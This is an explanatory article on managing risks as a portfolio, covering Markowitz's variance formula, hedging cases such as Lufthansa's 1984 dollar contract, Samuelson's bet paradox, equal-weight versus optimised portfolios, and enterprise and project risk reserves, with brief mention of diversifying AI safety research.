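# The portfolio approach to risk: balancing risks and opportunities as a whole

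## What it means to manage risks as a portfolio

The portfolio approach to risk means deciding which risks to take, and which to pay to avoid, by judging how each one affects the overall result. It comes from finance, where an investor holds many shares and cares about their combined return. Companies, public agencies and research funders have since adopted it. Its central claim is that nobody can tell how dangerous an option is without knowing what other risks its holder faces. A gamble that would be reckless alone can reduce the overall risk if it tends to succeed when other things go wrong, and a precaution that looks prudent alone can increase it.

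Lufthansa, the German airline, took a precaution of that sort in the autumn of 1984. It had agreed to buy $3 billion worth of aircraft from Boeing, and the dollar was strong and looked likely to rise further, which would have made the aircraft more expensive in Deutschmarks. So the airline bought a forward contract to fix the exchange rate on $1.5 billion of the purchase. But Lufthansa's cash flow also rose and fell with the dollar, according to *A Survey of Corporate Risk Management* (Bishop, 1996). When the dollar rose, the aircraft cost more but the airline took in more cash, so the two exposures already offset each other, at least in part. The forward contract gained when the dollar rose and lost when it fell, just as the airline's income did, so it undid some of that protection.

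The dollar then fell by around 30 percent from its peak. Ivey Business School's *Lufthansa*, a teaching note on the case, puts the contract rate at 3.20 marks per dollar and the market rate in January 1986 at 2.3, a difference of about 1.35 billion marks on $1.5 billion. Critics accused Heinz Ruhnau, who had made the decision, of reckless speculation. They said he had bought when the dollar was at its height, had covered half the price when he should have covered all or none, should have used options, and should not have bought from Boeing. The critics, too, were looking at the aircraft order by itself, without considering the airline's dollar income.

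Whether the contract raised Lufthansa's total risk depends on how much of its cash flow moved with the dollar. If that amount had been small compared with the $3 billion bill, hedging half the bill would have been reasonable. But Lufthansa would have had to calculate the amount to know, and a policy of hedging orders one at a time gives a company no reason to do so.

### The basic terms

A person's or organisation's exposure is the range of losses and gains it faces, with their probabilities. Lufthansa's exposure to the dollar, for instance, included the aircraft bill, the income and the forward contract. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004), a widely used framework from a committee of American accounting and finance associations, defines a risk as the possibility of an event that harms an organisation's objectives and an opportunity as the possibility of one that helps them.

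Suppose an investor puts 100 euros into a venture that will return either 60 or 140 euros, with equal chances. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and here it is 100. The variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. Both outcomes are 40 away, so the variance is 1,600. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 40, and is easier to interpret because it is in euros. Both measures rise with good surprises as well as bad ones. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), which updates the earlier framework, points out that finishing ahead of schedule can worry an organisation as much as finishing late, so including good surprises in a measure of risk can make sense, odd as it may seem.

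Correlation measures, on a scale from -1 to 1, how closely two outcomes move together. Suppose the investor now splits the 100 euros equally between two ventures of the same kind. If their correlation is 1, they succeed or fail together, so the investor still ends with 60 or 140 and the split does not reduce the risk. If they are independent, one success and one failure cancel out half the time, and the standard deviation drops from 40 to about 28. If their correlation is -1, one venture always succeeds when the other fails, and the investor gets 100 every time. The expected value is 100 in all three cases.

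Insurers can partly achieve the last case. A life insurance policy pays out when the customer dies, and an annuity pays until the customer dies, so if people live longer, life insurance becomes cheaper to provide and annuities become more expensive. Cox and Lin (2007), in *Natural Hedging of Life and Annuity Mortality Risks*, found evidence that annuity sellers with a better balance between the two products tend to charge lower premiums than similar insurers, which suggests that the offset is worth money.

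Diversification means dividing resources among options that do not all fail together. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper that founded modern portfolio theory, observed that sixty different railway shares make a less diversified portfolio than the same sum spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. A hedge is a holding or action chosen because it pays off when another part of the portfolio does badly. For example, a company that builds a factory abroad can hedge by borrowing in the local currency. If the currency falls, the factory's earnings are worth less at home, but so is the debt. A good hedge often looks like a bad investment when examined alone, because it loses money when the rest of the portfolio does well.

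How much this matters depends on the holder's attitude to spread. A risk-averse investor prefers a certain 100 euros to the venture that returns 60 or 140, and might even settle for a certain 95. A risk-neutral investor cares only about expected value and would be indifferent between the venture and the certain 100. Markowitz showed that such an investor can do no better than to put everything into the part of the portfolio with the highest expected return, because a portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its parts. Mixing can match that result only if several parts tie for the highest. Markowitz took this as a refutation of the rule of maximizing expected return, because he considered diversification "both observed and sensible". A risk-neutral reader could accept the argument but keep the rule and see no need to diversify.

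### Three ways in which outcomes combine

Markowitz's results apply to outcomes that are added together. People now also use the word "portfolio" for collections of safeguards or research projects, whose outcomes combine differently, so correlation causes a different kind of harm.

In finance, an investor's return is the sum of the returns on the holdings, and an insurer's bill for the year is the sum of its claims. Correlation changes the spread of a sum but not its expected value, so a risk-neutral person can ignore it. For everyone else, it limits how much adding more holdings can reduce risk. Markowitz (1976) wrote in *Markowitz Revisited* that when holdings tend strongly to move together, the spread stays wide no matter how many there are. The National Research Council's *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005), written about US Department of Energy projects, gives the example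 of a rise in the price of steel, which increases the cost of every project that uses it. An overrun on one project is therefore a sign of overruns on the others, and savings elsewhere are less likely to cover it.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. COSO describes a company that caps the size of the trades in its investment portfolio. Some of its controls block forbidden trades, and others detect soon afterwards any that went through. Suppose each of two controls misses one forbidden trade in ten. If the misses are independent, one forbidden trade in a hundred gets past both. If the two controls always miss the same trades, one in ten gets past both and the second control is useless. Here correlation changes the expected harm, so a risk-neutral manager has as much reason to worry about it as a risk-averse one.

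When several safeguards fail at once, the reason is often a common cause, meaning one condition that disables them all. For example, both trading controls might rely on the same faulty record of prices. COSO's company mixes computerised checks with manual ones, which should help because a software fault does not stop a person from spotting a problem in a report, unless the same software produced the report.

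When research approaches compete, success may require only one of them to work. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues along these lines about work on the safety of advanced AI. Nobody yet knows how such systems will be designed, and if teams start from different assumptions it becomes more likely that "at least some of us will be right". As with safeguards, the whole effort fails only if every approach fails. Two independent approaches with a 10 percent chance each give a 19 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but if they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 10 percent. Complete dependence has a smaller effect here than it had on the bad trades, which it multiplied by ten, because safeguards usually work and speculative research usually doesn't.

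When managing risks as a portfolio, choosing approaches on their individual merits can go wrong. Suppose approach A has a 30 percent chance of working. Approach B has a 25 percent chance, but it rests on the same assumption as A and works only in cases where A works too. Approach C has a 10 percent chance and is independent of A. A funder who already supports A and needs only one success gains nothing by adding B. Adding C raises the chance of success from 30 to 37 percent, even though C is the least likely of the three to work.

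Real programmes tend to mix these structures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, gave two reasons in its 2016 agenda for pursuing several lines of work at once. A system that combined several safety features would deserve more confidence than a system with only one, which is the reasoning behind defence in depth. Some of the problems might also turn out to be unsolvable, in which case it would help to have worked on the others.

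Correlation between risks can sometimes help. The National Research Council gives the example of a chemical plant and a waste treatment facility that exists to serve it, and advises the owner to manage their risks as one. If each has a 90 percent chance of working and the pair is worthless unless both work, the pair has an 81 percent chance of succeeding when the risks are independent and a 90 percent chance when they are perfectly correlated.

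### From shares to research programmes

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli advised people to spread their goods. In 1952 Markowitz added a way to calculate how much a given split reduces risk, using a variance formula that includes the correlation between every pair of holdings. He shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Managers took much longer to adopt the idea. COSO's first framework for internal control dealt with objectives one at a time, and COSO acknowledges that it did not call for a portfolio view. The 2004 framework did, on the grounds that a risk that is unacceptable in one business unit may have an offsetting effect in another. In 2005 the National Research Council recommended the same approach to the Department of Energy and called the analogy with stock portfolios intentional. By 2017 Krakovna was applying it to research planning and philanthropy,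 and suggested that grant-makers keep drawing people from different backgrounds into AI safety, perhaps through a lottery among proposals that meet a quality standard.

The portfolio approach is harder to apply to projects than to shares. An investor can look up how two shares have moved in the past and can sell either of them tomorrow. The National Research Council concedes that a first-time project has no such record, that an owner cannot trade projects as an investor trades shares, and that regulators force some projects on an owner regardless of their effect on the portfolio as a whole. A research funder is probably in a worse position, because the correlation between two untested approaches has to be judged, and the people best placed to judge it often work on one of them.

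### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how to act on them.

One view is that a decision-maker should judge every risk by its effect on the whole portfolio. An option that looks bad alone may then deserve support because it offsets other risks, and several options that each look acceptable may together carry too much risk.

In research, managing risks as a portfolio also means spreading a field's effort over different assumptions when nobody knows which are true. A line of work is worth including if it covers a possibility that other groups neglect, even if most researchers doubt it will succeed.

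An opposing view is that money and effort should go wherever the expected value is highest, and that variety has no value in itself. On this view, a risk-neutral donor should spread resources across options only because of diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit spent on an option adds less than the one before. The best option then eventually becomes no better than the next.

The last position is that diversification can't be relied on when losses are extreme or linked. Losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are common enough to dominate the total, or a single cause may be able to strike every holding at once. In either case, diversifying may protect far less than the usual calculation implies, and it can even expose the holder to disasters that a narrower portfolio would have avoided.

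## The case for judging each risk by its effect on the whole

The case for looking at the whole portfolio rests on the variance formula that Markowitz used, which takes only a few lines to derive. The formula also shows when adding a riskier holding makes the portfolio safer.

### How much risk a split removes

Suppose an investor puts a share w of a fixed sum into holding 1 and the rest, 1 − w, into holding 2. The holdings have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r. If at the end of the year the holdings differ from their expected values by d₁ and d₂, the portfolio differs from its own by w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂.

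The variance is the average of that miss squared. Squaring the sum produces a term in d₁², a term in d₂² and twice the product of the two parts. The average of d₁² is s₁², and the average of d₂² is s₂². The average of d₁·d₂ is the covariance, which equals r·s₁·s₂. So:

variance = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

Correlation enters only through the last term. For two halves with a standard deviation of 10 each, the variance is 50 + 50r, where r is the correlation. The portfolio's standard deviation is then 10 at a correlation of 1, 8.66 at 0.5, 7.07 at 0, 5 at −0.5 and 0 at −1. Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 leaves some benefit. Markowitz noted in a footnote that mixing two portfolios of equal variance never raises the variance, and lowers it unless their returns are perfectly correlated.

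The same steps work for n equal parts, each with standard deviation s, where every pair has correlation r. Each part has a weight of 1/n, so its own variance contributes s²/n², and all n of them together contribute s²/n. Each part also pairs with n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) covariance terms of r·s²/n² each. Adding everything up gives:

variance = s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

With s = 10, the portfolio's standard deviation falls like this:

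| Number of equal parts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 6.63 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 6.08 |
| 20 | 2.24 | 5.79 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.54 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.48 |

An investor can make the risk as small as they like by dividing the investment further, provided the parts are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the first ten parts give most of the possible reduction in risk, the next ninety take off about half a point, and no number of parts gets the total below 5.48. Markowitz was arguing against an older rule that investors should spread their money over all the shares with the highest expected return and trust the law of large numbers to make the result nearly certain. He answered that returns move together too much for that, and that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance".

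Each holding's result can be split into a shared part, which affects all the holdings alike, and an individual part. At a correlation of 0.3, the shared part accounts for 30 of each holding's variance of 100, and the individual part for the other 70. The individual parts partly cancel, so in a portfolio of n holdings they add only 70/n to the portfolio's variance. The shared 30 remains however many holdings there are, which is why the standard deviation has a floor of 5.48, the square root of 30.

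It follows that ten holdings remove 90 percent of the variance that diversification can remove, and twenty remove 95 percent. Textbooks often say that the benefit runs out at 10 to 15 shares. *How efficient is naive portfolio diversification* (2004) questions what that advice means by "most" of the risk and puts the required number at 20.

A holding's own variance contributes little to the risk of a large portfolio. If a hundred equal holdings each have a variance of 100 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the portfolio's variance is 30.7. The holdings' own variances contribute 1 of that, or about 3 percent, and the covariances between them contribute the other 29.7. An investor who considers only how volatile each share is would therefore overlook most of the portfolio's risk.

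Large portfolios can't rely on negative correlations to solve it, either. If A tends to move against B, and B against C, then A and C will tend to move together. Three holdings can't all have correlations below −0.5 with one another, and for a hundred holdings the limit is about −0.01. The holdings in a large portfolio therefore can't all be good hedges for one another, though there may be a good hedge for a particular risk.

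### When a riskier option lowers the total

Suppose an investor has all their money in risk 1, with a standard deviation of 10, and considers risk 2, with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between them is 0.2. Risk 2 is twice as bad when judged on its own.

Now the investor moves 1 percent of the money from risk 1 to risk 2. The term for risk 1 falls from 100 to 98.01. The term for risk 2 adds only 0.04, because its variance of 400 is multiplied by the square of 1 percent. The covariance term adds 0.79. The portfolio's total variance is therefore 98.84, which makes it slightly safer than before.

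For a small enough shift, the newcomer's own variance drops out of the calculation. Moving a small share w takes away about 2w·s₁² and adds about 2w·r·s₁·s₂, so the shift lowers the variance if r·s₁·s₂ is less than s₁². Dividing both sides by s₁·s₂ gives the condition:

r < s₁/s₂

Here the ratio is 0.5, so any correlation below 0.5 makes a small move into risk 2 worthwhile. If risk 2 were less volatile than risk 1, the ratio would be above 1 and a small move would always help. If risk 2 were ten times as volatile as risk 1, the correlation would have to be below 0.1. The same test applies when risk 1 is a portfolio, and r is then the correlation between the new option and the investor's existing portfolio.

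As the share moved into risk 2 grows, that risk's own variance adds more to the total, so the standard deviation of the total is lowest at a particular share. That share is (s₁² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂), which here is 60/420, or about 14 percent, and it reduces the standard deviation of the total from 10 to 9.56.

That improvement is small and, by itself, might not cover the cost of trading. But riskier holdings often have higher expected returns. If risk 1 has an expected return of 4 percent and risk 2 has one of 8 percent, an investor with 14 percent in risk 2 expects about 4.6 percent and bears less risk than with risk 1 alone. With 29 percent in risk 2, the standard deviation is back to 10, the same as for risk 1 alone, but the expected return is above 5.1 percent. Putting more than 29 percent in risk 2 raises the expected return further, but the investor then bears more risk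 than with risk 1 alone.

Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other portfolio has less variance for at least the same expected return, or more expected return for no more variance. On a graph of return against risk, the efficient portfolios form a line that later writers named the efficient frontier. In the example, every portfolio with between 14 and 100 percent in risk 2 is on the frontier. Any portfolio with less than 14 percent in risk 2 is off it, including the one that looked safest, with everything in risk 1. A cautious investor and a bold one should choose different portfolios on the frontier, but neither has a reason to choose one off it.

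Diversification isn't always best. Markowitz allowed that one share could have such a high return and low variance that holding it alone would beat every mixture. He thought this would be rare, and that for most plausible beliefs about returns nearly all efficient portfolios would be diversified.

### Dividing a stake and adding a bet

In the example, every euro that went into risk 2 came out of risk 1. Often people instead keep what they have and add a new risk. The variance of the total is then s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂, with no weights to shrink the terms.

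Suppose the existing risk has a standard deviation of 10 and the new one a standard deviation of 4. If they are independent, the total standard deviation rises to 10.77. At a correlation of −0.5 it falls to 8.72, so the new risk works as a hedge. A hedge needs a negative correlation, but that may not be enough. At −0.1 the total still rises, to 10.39, because the offset is smaller than the variance the new risk adds. The total falls only if the correlation is below −s₂/(2s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the existing and new risks. Here that threshold is −0.2.

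A hedge can also be too large. At a correlation of −0.5, the best hedge has a standard deviation of 5 and reduces the total to 8.66. A hedge with a standard deviation of 10 brings the total back to its original 10, and a larger one raises it further. Lufthansa's forward contract was likewise added to an existing exposure, so it could reduce the airline's risk only if it moved against the rest of that exposure strongly enough.

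A low positive correlation, then, is a reason to divide a fixed stake, but not to add to it. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who confused dividing a stake with adding to it. Samuelson had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said that he would accept a hundred such bets.

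The colleague's reasoning is understandable. He would need only 34 wins in a hundred tosses to come out ahead, and the chance of at least that many is above 99 percent. But the hundred bets are a much larger gamble. A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $150, while a hundred have an expected gain of $5,000, a standard deviation of $1,500 and a worst case of losing $10,000. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets at a hundredth of the size, $2 against $1. The expected gain would still have been $50, but the standard deviation would have fallen from $150 to $15.

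He made the same point about insurers. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose, although people say that insuring more ships reduces its risk. Its owners become safer if each sells half of their shares to someone new, even if the company insures no more ships. Insurers reduce risk, he wrote, "not so much by adding new risks as by subdividing risks among more people". The paper influenced mathematical economists but apparently never reached the people who insure property, according to the *Introduction to Reprints of Risk and Uncertainty*, which accompanied a reprint intended for them.

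Samuelson also proved a theorem about his colleague's answer. It applies to people who maximise expected utility, meaning they put a value on each possible level of wealth and choose the option with the highest average value. If such a person would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach during a series of such bets, they should refuse the series. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the person would rather not take the hundredth, so they would be better off with 99. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth toss, and so on down to the first.

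The colleague could reply that he follows a different rule and takes any option that is more likely than not to leave him better off. Samuelson showed that this rule has bad consequences. A person who followed it would have to accept a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 percent chance of losing a million. The rule can also make preferences circular, so that a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

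The theorem applies only if the person would dislike the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach. Suppose the colleague counts each dollar of overall loss as heavily as four dollars of gain. One bet is then worth −100 to him and two are worth −50, so he refuses both offers, as the real colleague did. Three bets are worth +37.5, so he accepts. All three choices maximise his expected utility. The theorem doesn't apply to him because he would accept another single bet once he was $200 ahead.

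Samuelson conceded the point in his last footnote, where he warned against stretching the theorem too far. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite normal. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, returned to such examples for people who become more willing to take risks as they get richer. So the colleague may have been rational, but he was wrong if he thought that the hundred bets had a smaller spread than one.

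### What variance leaves out

All of these results use variance as the measure of risk, which gives outcomes above the expected value the same weight as outcomes equally far below it. Suppose an investor can put 100 euros into either of two ventures. The first returns 80 euros with a probability of 80 percent and 180 euros otherwise. The second returns 120 euros with a probability of 80 percent and 20 euros otherwise. Both have an expected value of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 40 euros, so these two measures don't distinguish them, even though the first can lose at most 20 euros and the second can lose 80.

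Markowitz knew about this. He noted that people who like to gamble may care about the lopsidedness of outcomes as well as their spread, and he recommended his rule for investment rather than speculation. Some other measures cover only the bad outcomes. One is Value-at-Risk, the loss that is exceeded with no more than a stated probability. At a probability of 10 percent, it is 20 euros for the first venture and 80 for the second, so it distinguishes between them. When gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, variance and Value-at-Risk will usually rank options the same way. Their rankings can differ when a few extreme losses dominate, but Value-at-Risk then has problems of its own.

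Changing the measure doesn't help if the probabilities are wrong. Uberti (2026), in *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question*, points out that a measure calculated from past returns measures risk only if the future resembles the past. He compares the investor to someone walking in Chicago in winter, when ice sometimes falls from the skyscrapers. A sensible pedestrian keeps away from the buildings without calculating the odds. Uberti concludes that investors should learn to recognise dangerous periods and reduce their exposure during them, and worry less about minimising a particular measure.

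But he adds that moving away from the buildings brings the pedestrian closer to the road, where a taxi might skid on the ice, so even the pedestrian has to weigh one danger against another.

### Where the numbers come from

An investor who wants to find the efficient frontier for 50 shares needs 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 correlations. Markowitz said little about how to estimate them beyond suggesting that investors start with past statistics and let experienced people adjust the figures. He admitted that estimation was a story of which he had read "only the first page of the first chapter".

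Expected returns are the hardest to estimate. If a share's returns have a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, the average return over ten years has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so an investor can hardly distinguish a share that earns 8 percent a year from one that earns 2 percent. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 400 years of data.

Small errors of this sort can do great damage. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives the example of two assets, each with a true expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula puts 635 percent of the money into the first asset and −535 percent into the second, which means selling borrowed shares of the second to buy more of the first. Because the two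 assets are almost identical, the imaginary one-point difference looks like a nearly riskless profit.

Uberti cites a 1993 estimate that errors in expected returns do about ten times as much damage as errors in variances and twenty times as much as errors in covariances. Errors in variances and correlations still matter, though. If the correlation was really 0.6, the investor who moved 14 percent into risk 2 raised the standard deviation of the total to 10.54 instead of lowering it to 9.56. Correlations also tend to jump in a crisis, when the investor most needs them to stay low.

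*Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) notes that in practice each new asset adds parameters to estimate, and that errors in these estimates hurt the portfolio's later performance. In theory a wider choice can only help, since an investor can ignore the extra options, but estimation errors give investors a reason to hold fewer assets that has nothing to do with overconfidence or a taste for gambling.

### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

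A much simpler way to diversify is to divide the money equally, without estimating anything. Economists call this the 1/N rule, where N is the number of assets. A fourth-century rabbi, Issac bar Aha, advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third on hand.

In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the rule with 14 models for choosing an optimal portfolio, several of them designed to cope with estimation error. Their data were seven sets of monthly returns, including those of American industries and international share indices. For each model, they used a window of past data, typically ten years, to choose a portfolio for the following month. They then moved the window forward by a month and repeated this, so they always tested a portfolio on returns they had not used to choose it.

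They judged the portfolios on three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading the strategy requires. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. The model that performed best on the Sharpe ratio ignored expected returns and minimised variance, with a ban on selling borrowed shares. It significantly outperformed 1/N in none of the seven datasets in the 2006 draft, and in one in the published version.

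DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. They said they were using 1/N as a benchmark and weren't recommending it.

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, later derived almost the same figures from theory. They assumed that the best possible portfolio has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and that equal shares achieve 85 percent of it. Under the same assumptions, their formula implies that a portfolio of 25 assets optimised using ten years of data would achieve only about 27 percent.

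They also explained why equal shares do so well. If one shared factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks are specific to each asset, then with enough assets those individual risks cancel out under the 1/N rule. Only the shared factor remains, and no other portfolio can do better. The result no longer holds with several shared factors, and stocks in the S&P 500 don't seem to fit the one-factor case perfectly.

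In the main reply, *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), Kritzman, Page and Turkington blamed the short windows. Five or ten years of returns can produce absurd expectations, such as that shares will lose money for ever, and any method that relies on them will do badly. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the estimates came from longer samples, even though those estimates were still naive.

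Both results can be right. *Bounds on Portfolio Quality* (2014) examined ten American industries and the market as a whole from 1927 to 2013. Equal shares had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the portfolio that was best in hindsight. If 0.99 is the true maximum, any method with only five years of data has an expected Sharpe ratio of at most 0.57. Equal shares therefore do better than optimisation on a short sample but worse on a long one. The long sample somewhat overstates the benefit of optimisation, because nobody in 1927 could have known which weights would turn out best.

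Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argued that the original study's design favoured 1/N by concentrating on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even a modest ability to forecast returns gain a lot from optimising. That may be true, but investors would have to know they have this ability, and many who think they do are probably wrong.

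Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no strategy beat 1/N across all the datasets and measures, although more strategies beat it on some of them than before. The results were erratic. The basic optimising method, for example, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 in a dataset of 24 portfolios, where 1/N had 0.19, but only 0.06 on American industries, where 1/N had 0.22.

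A milder method, which weights assets so that each contributes the same amount of risk to the total, did better. It had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in three of the six datasets, though sometimes by a very small margin. An investor who uses this method judges each holding by its effect on the whole and doesn't need to estimate expected returns.

Many researchers now start from equal shares and move towards the optimised weights only as far as the data justify. An investor with no confidence in the estimates should stay with equal shares. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that the most cautious portfolio approaches equal shares (1/N) as uncertainty about the returns grows without limit.

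Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of this kind in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, using forecasts of how much American shares would earn above safe bonds. Deciding how much weight to give each of their 13 forecasts is mathematically the same problem as choosing a portfolio. For forecasts one month ahead, the mixture beat both equal and optimised weights. At one and two years, methods closer to full optimisation did best. The gains shrank when they extended the data to the end of 2024.

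They also state that equal shares have the lowest possible variance exactly when every holding has the same covariance with the equally divided whole. The pair of risks with standard deviations of 10 and 20 does not meet this condition. At a correlation of 0.2, risk 1 has a covariance of 70 with an equal split and risk 2 has one of 220, so an investor can lower the variance by holding less of risk 2.

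Equal division also depends on how the investor lists the options. Suppose there are ten, each with a standard deviation of 10, but nine of them always move together and the tenth is independent. Equal shares put 90 percent of the money into what is effectively one risk, and the standard deviation of the total is 9.06. An investor who notices the duplication can put half the money into the nine and half into the tenth, which reduces the standard deviation to 7.07. The investor only needs to know that the nine move together, and doesn't need a forecast of returns or precise correlations.

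## How organisations pool their risks and opportunities

Enterprise risk management (ERM) applies the portfolio approach to a whole organisation. Traditionally, a company's finance department deals with currency risk, its insurance department with fires and accidents, and its personnel department with staff risks. Under ERM, one person, often a chief risk officer, considers all of these together and decides which to reduce based on how each affects the company's total risk.

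The fourteenth of the twenty principles in COSO's 2017 framework is that an organisation "develops and evaluates a portfolio view of risk". According to CPA Exam Coach's *BAR07-25 ERM*, a study aid for accountants, COSO defines this as a composite view of the risks an organisation faces, which lets managers and the board consider their types, severity and interdependencies. Under earlier principles, the organisation decides how much risk it is willing to bear, which COSO calls its risk appetite, and then identifies, assesses and ranks its risks and responds to them. None of the twenty principles specifies how to add up the risks.

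### A programme of projects

The National Research Council advised the US Department of Energy, which runs many large projects at once, to begin with a current assessment of every significant project's cost, schedule, scope and performance. The department should then update the assessment whenever a project starts, finishes or makes progress. The council also recommended using the same procedure for all projects and preventing people who want a project to go ahead from influencing the result.

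The entries need a common scale. COSO prefers to express each risk in the same unit as the objective it affects, so if the objective is to stay within budget, a delay should appear as the money it would cost. Kähkönen and Artto (2000), in *Balancing project risks and opportunities*, recommend measuring threats and opportunities from the same base estimate. Suppose contaminated ground has a 20 percent chance of adding $10 million to a project's cost, and reusing old equipment has a 30 percent chance of saving $5 million. The expected effects are an extra $2 million and a saving of $1.5 million, which leaves a net increase of $0.5 million. A list of threats alone would show the full $2 million and make the project look worse than it is. Kähkönen and Artto found that people need separate checklists for opportunities, because looking for savings requires different thinking from looking for problems.

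Next, the owner has to judge how the risks depend on each other, which for one-off projects means looking for shared causes. Besides the price of steel, the National Research Council mentions plants built to the same design, where a flaw found in one is probably present in all of them. An owner may be unable to avoid such links but should at least know about them. An owner with many projects can also keep consistent records and eventually use them to estimate the correlations.

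The owner can then work out the contingency, which is the money to set aside for overruns. Suppose there are 25 projects, and the cost of each is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation of $10 million. The table shows the contingency needed, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 separate reserves, each with a 90 percent chance of being enough | 320 | 320 |
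| One common reserve with a 90 percent chance of being enough | 64 | 184 |
| One common reserve with a 99 percent chance of being enough | 116 | 333 |

The National Research Council suggests that managers might accept a fairly high risk of overrunning on a small package of work, a lower risk on a project and the lowest on the whole programme. If the costs are independent, a common reserve that provides 99 percent confidence costs about a third as much as separate reserves. If the costs have a correlation of 0.3, the common reserve costs slightly more than the separate ones. Setting aside too much also does harm, because the money could have paid for other projects.

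Finally, the owner compares the total with the risk it is willing to bear. If a proposed project would raise the total too far, the National Research Council says the owner can drop the project, change it, postpone it until some of the risky projects have finished, or accept the extra risk.

An owner can also pay someone else to take a risk, and considering all the risks together changes which ones are worth paying for. *The Impact of Enterprise Risk Management on the Marginal Cost* (Eckles, Hoyt and Miller, 2011) shows this with a two-division company. To put numbers into the paper's algebra, suppose division A has a 30 percent chance of losing $10 million. Division B has a 20 percent chance of losing $15 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $30 million. At a fair price, insuring any one of these three losses costs $3 million.

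If each division gets $3 million to spend, A insures its only loss and B insures its larger one. The company still has a 20 percent chance of losing $15 million, with a standard deviation of $6 million. A single manager with the whole $6 million would insure both of B's losses and leave A uninsured. The company would then have a 30 percent chance of losing $10 million, with a standard deviation of about $4.6 million. Both choices cost the same and leave an expected loss of $3 million, but the single manager's choice leaves the company with less risk.

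### Why a common reserve can run out

A shared reserve works only if savings on some projects pay for overruns on others. The National Research Council offers two explanations for why so few projects seem to finish under budget.

One problem is that cost estimates can be too low. People who want a project approved have a reason to understate its cost, since the sponsor is unlikely to cancel it halfway. Senior managers may also cut honest estimates because they assume they are padded.

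The other is that projects keep their savings. When a project overruns, its leader asks for more money and gets it, while the leader of a project that could have finished under budget spends the surplus on better instruments or nicer offices. Managers may also move a good project leader to a project in trouble, and the project they leave then gets worse.

This can invalidate the calculation in the table even if every estimate is unbiased. If the 25 projects are independent but each spends whatever it saves, the overruns average about $4 million per project, or $100 million in total. A common reserve of $64 million, which should have had a 10% chance of running out, would then have about a 90% chance. The accounts would not show why, because they record only what each project spent. Later estimates would be based on those inflated costs.

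The National Research Council therefore wants the reserve held at the top of the organisation by people who don't advocate for any particular project. It would let projects share in the money they save, and give a manager who finishes $1 million under budget as much credit as one who prevents a $1 million overrun. If the budget shrinks, it would have the organisation delay or cancel the least important projects and fund the rest fully.

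Luciano (2007), in *Risk management at the portfolio level*, proposes running the reserve like an insurance company. Each project pays a premium based on its risks, so one with a 10 percent chance of losing $5 million might pay about $500,000. The reserve is meant only to cover losses, not to make a profit. Managers would still have to look after their projects, just as people with car insurance still lock their cars. But a premium based only on expected loss is too low for a project whose costs tend to rise when other projects' costs do, because that project adds more to the reserve the organisation needs.

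### The insurers' formula

The law requires European insurers to add up their risks. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should happen no more than once in 200 years. This amount of capital is the Value-at-Risk, described earlier, at a probability of 0.5 percent.

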